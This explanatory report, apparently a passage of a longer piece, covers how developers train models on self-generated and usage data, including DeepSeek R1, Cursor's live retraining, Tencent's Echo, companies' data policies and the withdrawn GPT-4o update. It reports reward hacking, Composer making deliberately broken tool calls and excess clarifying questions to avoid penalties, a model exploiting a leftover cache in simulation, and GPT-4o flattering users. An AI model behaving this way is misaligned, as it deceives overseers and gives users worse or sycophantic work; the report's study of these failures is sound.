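Dev3 started from the base model, so it could gain Dev2's skills only through text that Dev2 had generated. It still matched or exceeded Dev2 in competition mathematics and programming. The base model had solved only 15.6% of the AIME problems at the start of R1-Zero's training. One round of training on filtered, mostly self-generated text was therefore enough to transfer the gains from reinforcement learning.

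Dev3 scored 5.5 points lower than Dev2 on C-Eval and 3.3 points lower on SimpleQA. The final stage of reinforcement learning recovered most of the C-Eval loss and raised the SimpleQA score above Dev2's. These scores cannot isolate the cause of the drops, because the developers changed the starting weights and the data mixture at the same time.

For the same reason, the gains don't show that restarting is better than continuing. Guo and colleagues attribute the improvements on AlpacaEval and Aider-Polyglot to the general and code-engineering data added before Dev3. Continuing from Dev2 on the same 800,000 examples would help separate the effect of restarting from that of the added data. Restarting without the other 200,000 examples would show what those examples contributed.

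The loop also has far fewer rounds than most collapse experiments. R1-Zero's edited solutions trained Dev1, and Dev2's filtered solutions trained Dev3. In each round, DeepSeek checked solutions for correctness and restarted from weights trained on trillions of tokens of other text. R1 is good evidence that a high self-generated share is not harmful in itself, but it doesn't show that the same share would be safe for twenty releases.

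For general requests, DeepSeek used a less reliable check, a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 had judged each pair four times, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average preference. *DeepSeek-R1* shows a run in which the score from this reward model kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The model being trained had learned to raise its score without giving better answers. DeepSeek therefore used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

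That differs from Llama 2 and 3, where people made the comparisons used to train the main reward model. If a related model chooses the better answer, the selection step adds less information from outside the loop, and the judging model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the answers. Checking answers against a mathematical answer key doesn't have this weakness.

### Recipes since R1

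The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B later followed R1's basic pattern. It gives the proportions as roughly three quarters reasoning data and one quarter general data, but these describe DeepSeek's set, and Alibaba and Xiaomi may have used a different mix.

Restarts were still in use in 2026, for instance in the pipeline that *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* describes. When filtering the model's solutions, its developers favoured questions on which the surviving solutions agreed, because agreement suggests that a correct answer was not a lucky guess. They drew the questions from a pool balanced across types of task, which helps keep a wide range of skills in the new set. But favouring agreement could still remove questions that are difficult for the model, much as Meta's strict code filter did.

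*Motif 3* (2026) describes a restart in which the early model had a smaller role. The developers trained a preliminary model to find the decisions that probably caused attempts at multi-step tasks to fail. They used it only to build data, then trained the final model from the pretrained checkpoint. Most of the fine-tuning corpus came from Nvidia's Nemotron datasets, supplemented by broadly collected and synthetic data. A model can therefore influence its successor's training set by helping select or repair examples, even if it writes little of the text.

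*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline similar to that of its predecessor, V3.2, except that on-policy distillation replaces the final, mixed stage of reinforcement learning. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained writes the answers and learns from the probabilities that teacher models, in this case specialist models, assign to each token. The text is as fresh and self-generated as in reinforcement learning, but the guidance comes from other models instead of a single score for each answer.

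Other developers have moved away from self-generated text altogether. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of public instruction data, human-written prompts and synthetic instructions from stronger models. *Marathoner* (2026) accounts for its data more clearly. Its developers had Kimi K3, a large model from another company, attempt 53,000 computer tasks with each of three software tools. They kept 40,820 successful attempts and used them to fine-tune a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. If Kimi K3 attempted each task once per tool, they kept about a quarter of its 159,000 attempts. The fine-tuning set was entirely model-written, but its self-generated share was zero because none of it came from the Qwen model.

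This makes it hard to say how the typical self-generated share has changed. Between Llama 2 and R1, the documented pipelines came to rely more on model-written answers, and correctness checks partly replaced human preferences. But these pipelines come from a few developers who chose to publish their methods. Arcee lists the kinds of data it used but not their proportions. R1's 75% is unusually well documented, but it is not an industry average.

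Restarting also changes what it means to reuse old data. *AutoSFT* (2026) describes an automated system that repeatedly redesigned a fine-tuning mixture and retrained the base model on each version. In round 24, the system tried to "replay" the selection from round 9, its best so far. Since the new model inherited nothing from the round 9 model, replay meant choosing a similar mixture from the same pool. The new mixture left out 599 of round 9's 34,184 examples and added 698 others, for a total of 34,283.

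In a continuation, replay trains a model again on data it has already learned from. If developers instead restart post-training, the model has not yet been trained on any of the examples, so old data affect it only if the developers select them again.

Some evidence suggests that including older outside data can help models learn a new task as well as prevent forgetting. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) mixed generic web text into the later stage of training, when models learned a target task. The total number of training steps stayed the same, and using more web text late in training meant using less of it earlier. With the best mixture, models used the target data 1.87 times as efficiently for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. The smaller benefit for code may be due to the web corpus, which excluded code. The models did not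 generate the target datasets themselves, so the best share of web text in these experiments is not a recommended limit on self-generated data.

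## Cursor's coding models, retrained on fresh usage every few hours

Cursor makes a code editor in which AI models suggest edits and carry out programming tasks. It retrains some of these models on deployment traces that are only hours old, and it deliberately avoids older ones. This loop is an exception to Hardt's remark that practical pipelines rarely discard data. Meta did the opposite with Llama 2, adding old answers back, which seemed to repair a lost skill.

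Cursor has described retraining two of its models on fresh usage. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit as they type. Composer is an agent that takes a request, then reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Nearly everything public about this retraining comes from Cursor itself.

### Tab and the decision to suggest nothing

Cursor used the method on Tab first. According to Jain, Jackson and Kravtsov (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. For each one it either shows a suggestion, which the programmer accepts or rejects, or shows nothing. In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

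0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows suggestions only above that threshold. The real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, from the same family of algorithms as REINFORCE. Rejected suggestions receive negative rewards, so the model learns from them as well as from accepted ones. In September 2025, deploying a new version and collecting data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

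The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

### The five-hour cycle for Composer

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar loop for Composer. It has six steps:

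1. Serve the current checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.
2. Collect billions of tokens of their interactions with it.
3. Turn the users' responses into rewards.
4. Adjust the weights according to those rewards.
5. Run a set of tests to look for significant regressions.
6. If the results are good, deploy the new checkpoint and start again.

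The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day. This speed is possible because most interactions are short, and users usually respond to an edit within an hour.

Cursor appears to replace the data in each round but keep training the same weights. Jain and colleagues describe each round of Tab training as a further step for the same model. For Composer, Jackson and colleagues write of adjusting all the weights after each batch, which implies that the weights carry over, though they don't quite say so. They mention no human-written examples, older traces or simulated tasks in the live updates. If Cursor adds none, Composer wrote everything that these updates make more or less likely, so the self-generated share is 100%.

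The replacement experiments that damaged small language models used the same share. But those models imitated every output, whereas Cursor's updates push Composer away from outputs users disliked. Outside information also enters every cycle through users' requests, files and reactions.

### Why Cursor avoids older traces

The policy gradient formula averages over outputs of the model being updated. After an update, the existing samples come from a slightly different model, so they no longer give an unbiased estimate of how to improve the current one. Jain and colleagues therefore redeploy Tab to get new samples. Jackson and colleagues add that users' reactions are a noisy signal even when the data are fresh. They expect older data to make training harder and more likely to push behaviours "past the point where they stop improving the objective".

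They don't explain this risk further, but an invented example shows how it can arise. Suppose Composer's explanations run from 100 to 300 words and users respond better to the shorter ones. One update makes the explanations shorter. If the developer keeps training on the same traces, each update will keep favoring shorter explanations. The traces contain no ten-word explanations, so they can't show that explanations this short annoy users. Fresh traces would show when shortening had stopped helping. Importance weighting, described earlier, can correct for how often the old model gave each answer, but it can't supply reactions to answers the old model never gave.

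Discarding old traces could still make the model lose rare skills. Tab's high request volume reduces this risk somewhat. At 400 million requests a day, a two-hour round covers about 33 million requests, so a programming language that appears in one request per million would still appear about 33 times. Composer's agent sessions are presumably much less frequent. Jackson and colleagues report no test of rare skills and no comparison with a version that replays some older traces.

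Staleness is also a matter of degree. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer 2, says that about half the computing capacity sits idle in simulated training if the trainer waits for every session to finish before updating the model. Running training and sampling at the same time makes some of the data slightly old and may reduce the quality of the updates by a few per cent, but it saves a much larger share of computing time.

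### The reported gains

Cursor tested the loop on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These figures are self-reported. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, error margins or starting rates, and don't say how many cycles produced the gains or whether the changes are relative or absolute. The results suggest that several cycles of training on fresh, self-generated data don't necessarily make a model worse, but they provide little evidence about what happens over hundreds of cycles.

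The measures are also close to what the loop rewards. A user may keep an edit that contains a hidden bug. And if Cursor counts persistence per edit, the rate would rise when Composer attempts only safe edits, even if Composer becomes less useful. Something like this happened at one point.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

At first, Cursor discarded traces in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded traces brought no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples.

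The failure shows that discarding an output can have opposite effects in different kinds of training. STaR trains a model to imitate the answers it keeps, so leaving out a bad answer makes such answers rarer. When training also penalises failures, leaving out a bad output exempts it from the penalty. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer's genuine attempts at a certain kind of task succeed 20% of the time. A genuine attempt has an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken call effectively has a reward of zero. Updates therefore make genuine attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, broken calls can become more common without any update rewarding them.

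In the other failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but a quirk in the reward meant that Composer never did worse by asking more. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate would have dropped steeply if they had left the problem alone. They noticed it through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate.

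Human-written examples might have slowed this drift, as outside data did for the favoured trait in the earlier example. Demonstrations of programmers simply making the edit would have pulled Composer back towards editing. But diluting the data this way would have left the faulty reward in place and would probably have slowed useful changes too. A loop with little or no dilution needs either a correct reward or someone who quickly notices when the reward is wrong.

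Short cycles make this more urgent. Suppose Composer asks a question in 10% of tasks and each cycle raises the odds of asking by a tenth. After 23 cycles, it would ask in about half of them. At five hours a cycle, that would take about five days. A developer that released a new model every three months would take almost six years to reach the same point. Short cycles also let Cursor deploy a corrected reward within hours.

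Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to succeed with such tricks, because people trying to get work done notice when it fails. They write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads by definition to a better model. Both failures, however, came from rewards that did not capture what users wanted. Users' reactions were already part of the loop, but it was Cursor's staff who found the excess questions, by watching the editing rate.

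Simulated tasks have produced similar problems. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that had to rebuild a deleted feature and worked out a missing function signature from a Python tool's leftover cache. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and that in simulation it tries tricks it has learned will earn more reward. Live training removes the difference between the training environment and real use, but a flawed reward then affects paying customers.

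### What keeps Composer from drifting

The live updates are a small last stage after much other training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Chan, Shalaby et al., 2026) describes how Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor first continued pretraining the model on a large data mix, mostly code, and then fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. The report doesn't mention training on live users.

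Nobody outside Cursor can calculate the self-generated share of the continued-pretraining data. Cassano says the mix included some web data, and he agreed with his interviewer's suggestion that Cursor's position gave it access to enough coding data to train at almost pretraining scale. Some of the mix may therefore come from usage, and could include code that earlier Composer models wrote. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a summary of the later Composer 2.5, lists that model's additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed.

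Cursor has published shares of computing power, which can be mistaken for shares of data. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive as saying that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that, according to Cursor, 85% of the computing power for Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning. Generating and training on long agent sessions takes a lot of computing power, so neither figure shows how much of the training text came from outside.

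In the simulated stage, Cursor never trains on the same prompt twice, and it penalises divergence from a reference model that Chan and colleagues don't specify. It would matter whether Cursor's live loop uses such a penalty and whether the reference stays fixed, because in the preference-tuning runs by Roe and colleagues, traits built up mainly when the reference changed with each round.

Chan and colleagues also report that the simulated training raised both Composer's average score and its best score over several attempts. Many of the self-training loops described earlier mainly improved the average score. The result suggests that on-policy training doesn't have to narrow the set of problems a model can solve, though Cursor hasn't published the same comparison for live training.

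The tests before each deployment are another check. CursorBench, the main one, consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers, so live training cannot change what counts as success on them. The median task in the current version requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests. Small losses can still add up if Cursor compares each checkpoint only with the one before it. A decline of a tenth of a point per cycle would be hard to detect, but it would reach ten points after 100 cycles, or three weeks. Comparing each checkpoint with an older, fixed one as well would reveal the decline.

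Users also supply independent information, because they write their own code and judge Composer's edits by whether their projects work. This information may become less independent over time, because the edits users keep become part of the code that the next checkpoint reads, and a growing share of that code may be Composer's own earlier work.

Finally, training does not continue on the same weights from one major release to the next. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, started again from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2. Any changes live training had made to an earlier version's weights therefore did not pass directly into the new one, although better rewards and tests could. Even a loop that ran without a break for the two months between those releases would complete at most about 290 cycles before the restart.

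The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor was training its next model from scratch instead of building on an outside base model, which makes the composition of its own pretraining data more important. Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company in August. Cursor did not say in that announcement or the one for Composer 2.5 whether it still retrains its models on live usage.

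### Training on users' corrections

Few other companies have described retraining on live usage in comparable detail. GitHub uses reinforcement learning to train the Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit. It released several major updates to that model after launch, but much less often than Cursor updates its models. Tencent has described a different approach, which trains a code-completion model on the code users eventually wrote.

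*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes this system for Tencent's CodeBuddy. When the model makes a suggestion, the software records the code before and after the cursor. Once the user has moved on, it extracts the code that is now between those two pieces. A stronger language model shortens the extract to the length of a useful suggestion, and another check removes doubtful examples. The completion model then learns to write the final version directly.

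These targets mix outside and self-generated data, since users may accept, change or replace a suggestion. Dong and colleagues report that AI wrote 35% to 38% of the code in users' sessions. A similar fraction of the raw extracts may be model-written, although filtering could change it, and the figure doesn't distinguish between versions of the model.

Over five months, the share of suggestions accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% among Tencent's developers and from 25.0% to 37.6% among external users. These results are also self-reported, and they don't measure the effect of repeated retraining. The team was improving its extraction, filtering and data mixture during those months, and used a fixed set of 50,000 examples for its main training runs.

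Echo can reuse a fixed dataset because its targets stay useful for longer than Cursor's rewards. A user's finished code is still a reasonable answer whichever model made the first suggestion, unless the user wrote a hasty workaround. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A reward for Composer's own output is most useful while Composer would still produce that output.

Like Cursor, Tencent had to keep its model from doing too little. Its training set includes cases where the model should suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, one such case for every ten ordinary ones worked best. Too many of these cases made the model less likely to suggest anything.

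*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) goes further in keeping old data. It describes a system from Fastino Labs that repairs small deployed models after a person or another language model marks their mistakes. Corrected examples make up 40% to 60% of each new training set. Another 25% to 35% are "hard negatives", inputs that closely resemble a known case but need a different answer. The remaining 10% to 20% come from the deployed model's earlier training data, to prevent forgetting. The system rejects an update if the new model gets more than two test examples wrong that were previously answered correctly.

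In seven test scenarios, this method improved performance or kept it level, while simple retraining lowered it by up to 43 points. That supports caution about retraining on raw logs, but Atreja and colleagues generated the logs artificially, with increasing amounts of noise, and their two "production-style" deployments used tasks from public benchmarks. The system also corrects labels, searches over training settings and rejects regressions, so the comparison doesn't show how much replaying old data contributed.

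## What developers of general assistants disclose about usage data in training

Cursor and Tencent have described how they turn usage into training data. The companies behind the large general assistants publish less about their training, but they tell users whose conversations they may use and how long they keep them. OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations with it, unless they opt out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. It is much less clear how many of these conversations enter training, and at which stage.

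### Whose conversations companies may use

Data sharing for training is on by default for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Users can opt out, but only for new conversations. OpenAI may also train on individuals' tasks in Codex, its coding agent. A separate setting controls whether OpenAI can train on the full environments in which Codex works.

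In August 2025, Anthropic offered users of Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans a choice about whether their chats and coding sessions would help train future models (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Existing users had until October 8 to decide, after which they had to pick a setting to keep using Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic had previously trained on these data only if users switched the setting on, and would now do so unless they switched it off. The default affects how much data is available for training, because people who click past a setting that is already on contribute conversations that an opt-in would not have collected.

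GitHub made a similar change to its Copilot coding assistant, announced in March 2026 in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google may train on a user's Gemini chats and on shared files and screens while a setting called Keep Activity is on, but it leaves out audio and live video by default.

| Company | Consumer data it may train on | How users stop it | How long it keeps the data |
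|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT conversations and Codex tasks | Opt out | Saved chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Anthropic | Claude chats and coding sessions | Turn off the training setting | Up to 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
| Google | Gemini chats and shared files | Turn off Keep Activity | 18 months by default, 3 years for chats that reviewers have seen, 72 hours if the setting is off |
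| GitHub | Copilot inputs, outputs and surrounding code, from April 24, 2026 | Opt out | No period in the announcement |

Business customers have different terms. According to *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI by default doesn't train on inputs or outputs from its business, education and healthcare products or from its API, through which other companies' software uses its models. Anthropic doesn't train on commercial customers' sessions unless they join a partner programme or send feedback, and GitHub excludes data from Copilot Business and Enterprise. Consumer data are therefore an uneven sample of what the models do. If lawyers or engineers mostly use an assistant through their employers, their requests will be scarce in the data available for training.

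Many of these exclusions don't apply when a user gives feedback. If someone who has opted out of training gives a ChatGPT answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Google has a similar rule, under which feedback can make the last 24 hours of a user's chats available for training. The rated conversations used in training can therefore come from a wider group of users than the unrated ones.

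### Permission to train and actual training data

A developer can use a conversation in several ways. It can train the next model to imitate the assistant's answer, which makes that answer self-generated data. It can take only the user's request and have the current model write new answers. Or it can use the user's reaction to train a reward model, without training a model to imitate either side of the conversation.

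The policies seldom distinguish between these uses. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* defines the "Content" that may be used to train its models as what users put in, such as prompts and files, while its help pages refer to whole conversations. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* also covers the entire conversation, but excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies it into the chat. Neither company says how often it uses its models' own answers as training targets.

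GitHub gives a more specific list, including ratings, the code around the cursor, and suggestions that users accepted or modified. A modified suggestion is partly the user's work. A suggestion written by another company's model wouldn't be self-generated data for GitHub's own model, even if the user left it unchanged.

GitHub is also unusual in reporting a benefit. It built its first models from public data and hand-crafted code samples, then spent a year adding interaction data from Microsoft employees. It reports "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but gives no figures and doesn't say how much of the new training set came from usage.

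Human reviewers at Google assess some Gemini answers and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models' future answers. A user's conversation then leads to a new example that a person wrote or edited. A company that used most of its conversations to find weaknesses in its models or to choose prompts could collect billions of them and still add little self-generated text to its supervised data.

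### How retention limits restrict accumulation

When a developer keeps usage data for a fixed period, its training data accumulates only within a sliding window, which includes traces from many releases but drops the oldest. If Anthropic keeps a conversation for at most five years, a model trained in 2032 cannot train on the original record of a 2026 conversation.

How much this removes depends on how fast usage grows. For a hypothetical product that has run for ten years, the table shows the share of all collected traces that would still be available.

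| Retention period | Constant usage | Usage doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 15% | 65% |
| 3 years | 30% | 88% |
| 5 years | 50% | 97% |

With rapid growth, most of the data are recent, so a five-year limit removes only 3%, which would come from the oldest models. Users' deletions and withdrawals would reduce the pool further, and less predictably.

Copies of a chat can remain after the user deletes it. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that the company schedules a deleted chat for permanent removal within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Anthropic sets a stricter rule in *How long do you store my data?*, where it promises not to train future models on deleted chats.

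OpenAI sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps data already in its training sets. It says in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that it keeps the information for as long as is reasonably necessary and periodically reviews the need. That would permit accumulation over many years, but OpenAI can keep data without training on them. When a court order required OpenAI to hold consumer chats beyond its usual deletion period, it told users that the order did not change their choices about training.

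These limits apply mainly to users' conversations. A developer can delete every conversation after 18 months and still keep its web archives, licensed books and human demonstrations, so the limits don't reproduce the replacement loop of the collapse experiments, which discarded the original data too, in a mixed training set. Deleting old chats could resemble replacement if a separate training stage used only chats, much as Cursor's live updates appear to use only coding sessions.

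### Why a trained model keeps the effect of deleted data

According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, deleting data or withdrawing consent affects only future training, so a user's data remain part of training runs that have already started and models that are already finished.

Deleting a conversation doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it, because training uses each example to adjust the weights. Similarly, if a teacher averages 1,000 test scores and later destroys one of the papers, the average doesn't change. To remove that student's influence, the teacher would have to recalculate the average from the other 999 scores. For a language model, this means retraining without the deleted conversation, which takes far more computation than deleting a file.

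European users can ask OpenAI to erase their personal data and can object to some uses of it. Anthropic offers similar rights but warns in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that they are limited and that requests about its training dataset are complex to carry out.

Whether a deleted conversation affects later releases depends on how the developer trains them. If the developer continues training the old model, the new one starts from weights that the conversation helped to set. If the developer restarts from a base model trained before the conversation took place, the conversation can still have an indirect effect. The old model may have generated answers or scored examples for the new training set, and those answers and scores may reflect what it learned from the deleted data. One conversation would usually have a tiny effect, but a habit learned from millions of them could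 persist in later models even after the developer deletes every original record.

### Lists of training sources without proportions

OpenAI names three main sources of training data for its models: public internet data, data from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It also says that some training processes "increasingly" use synthetic data, for instance prompts or multilingual examples where other data are scarce. It doesn't say how much synthetic data it uses or which models generate it.

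California law requires developers of generative AI to provide a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists the same sources, including users and synthetic data, and gives the total only as "trillions of tokens". OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018 and still does. The summary covers its systems together, so readers cannot tell which sources went into a particular model or in what proportions.

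Anthropic lists as sources of training data public web data, datasets it obtains from other businesses, data from users or crowd workers, and the chats and coding sessions that users allow it to use. The list does not include synthetic data, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic uses none, because the list covers only sources that may contain personal data.

The closest any of these companies comes to disclosing a proportion is OpenAI's statement, in an older post, that it relied "primarily" on publicly available information to teach its models. This probably holds for pretraining, given the size of web corpora, but readers can't infer from it what post-training sets contain. Those sets are much smaller, so the same traces would make up a far larger share of them.

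The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Providers must state whether they trained on users' interactions with the model or with their other services. They must also state whether they used AI-generated data and name certain models that produced it. They report the size of the whole training set as a broad range for each type of content, such as text or images. A provider can therefore complete the template without revealing what share of the data came from users or from its own models.

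### Model-written text that returns through the web

A developer can also collect its model's output without using any conversation records. OpenAI trains on public forums, blogs and other web pages. If someone posts a ChatGPT answer on a forum, OpenAI may collect the post as web text, whatever that person's chat settings. It may also collect a report that a business customer writes with ChatGPT and publishes online, even though it excludes the customer's conversations from training by default.

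OpenAI says it removes duplicates and filters out spam, hate speech, adult content and sites that aggregate personal information. It doesn't mention a filter for model-written text, although a spam filter would probably catch some of it. Website owners can block GPTBot, the program that collects pages for OpenAI's training, but this gives OpenAI no information about whether people or models wrote the remaining pages.

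DeepSeek found answers from OpenAI's models in its web data, which shows that one developer's model output can reach another developer's data through the web. Some of the AI-written code in Tencent users' sessions may also end up in public repositories. Neither case shows what share of all text on the web is written by models.

Even an accurate figure for how much of the web models wrote would not give the self-generated share of a developer's training data. Suppose models wrote 30% of the new pages in a crawl, and the developer's own models wrote a third of those. Then 10% of the new pages are self-generated. If new pages make up a fifth of the developer's web corpus and the rest dates from before chatbots, 2% of the corpus is self-generated. Filtering could raise or lower that share.

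The share of model-written pages is also hard to measure. A detector that catches 80% of model-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones would flag 12.5% of a collection in which 10% of pages are model-written. If only 1% were model-written, it would flag almost 6%, most of them by mistake. Pages that a person drafted and a model polished don't fit clearly into either group.

### How much of the "diluted and accumulating" account is documented

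Defenders of production training usually argue that developers dilute self-generated data with outside data and keep their earlier data. The companies' statements support parts of this argument.

| Part of the claim | What companies have documented | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Developers mix usage data with outside data | OpenAI and Anthropic name web, partner and user data as sources | That outside data form the larger part of every stage |
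| New outside data keep arriving | OpenAI says it continues to collect data | That they arrive as fast as model-written data |
| Developers keep older outside data | OpenAI sets no fixed limit on keeping training data | That each new model trains on the older data again |
| Traces accumulate across releases | Anthropic may keep consenting users' data for up to five years | That Anthropic reuses old traces instead of training mainly on recent ones |

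The inference is strongest for pretraining, because throwing away trillions of tokens of human text would be wasteful and no developer named here reports doing it. It is weaker for post-training, where Meta's pipelines reused some kinds of old data and dropped others. Almost no public evidence exists either way for traces from general assistants.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. This is one of the few cases in which a developer has publicly linked a change in an assistant's behaviour to a signal from its users. The size of the training set had little to do with the change.

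OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company built such updates. Developers start with a pretrained base model and fine-tune it on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then run reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI sets the weight of each.

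The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the model even more sycophantic.

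An invented example shows how two changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.4 points higher. If a developer gives one new signal 20% of the total weight and leaves 80% with the primary reward, the candid answer stays ahead by

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

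The result is the same if the developer tests only the other new signal. With both, the primary reward has 60% of the weight, and the candid answer's lead becomes

0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.04.

Training now favours flattery.

This calculation doesn't include the number of ratings, and a reward model trained on a modest set of them could score every answer in a long training run. Two versions could also have the same self-generated share and behave quite differently, because in this kind of reinforcement learning the model writes all the answers it learns from, whichever rewards score them. The bounds on how far selection can amplify a trait are for cases where outside data dilute it, so they don't apply directly here. According to OpenAI, the main restraint on flattery was another reward.

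OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, mostly looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's measures in these A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to please raters would tend to do well on them, so the test had some of the same bias as the new reward. None of the tests OpenAI ran before deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it.

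OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen that the model's behaviour was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this quickly because it had saved a copy of the old weights, whereas using old training data would have required another round of training.

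OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour or personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to revise how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily. OpenAI did not say in either account whether it had removed the thumbs-based reward or reduced its weight.

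The accounts don't establish that this reward caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It published no comparison with a model that had every change except the new reward, and no measurements of how much more sycophantic the update was. The shorter account says OpenAI regularly uses thumbs ratings to teach its models, so it is unclear how much the new signal differed from earlier uses of the same feedback.

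The episode also doesn't show model collapse, since the shift appeared in a single update and OpenAI doesn't link it to repeated training on the model's own answers. To find the cause, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and then test combinations of the changes.
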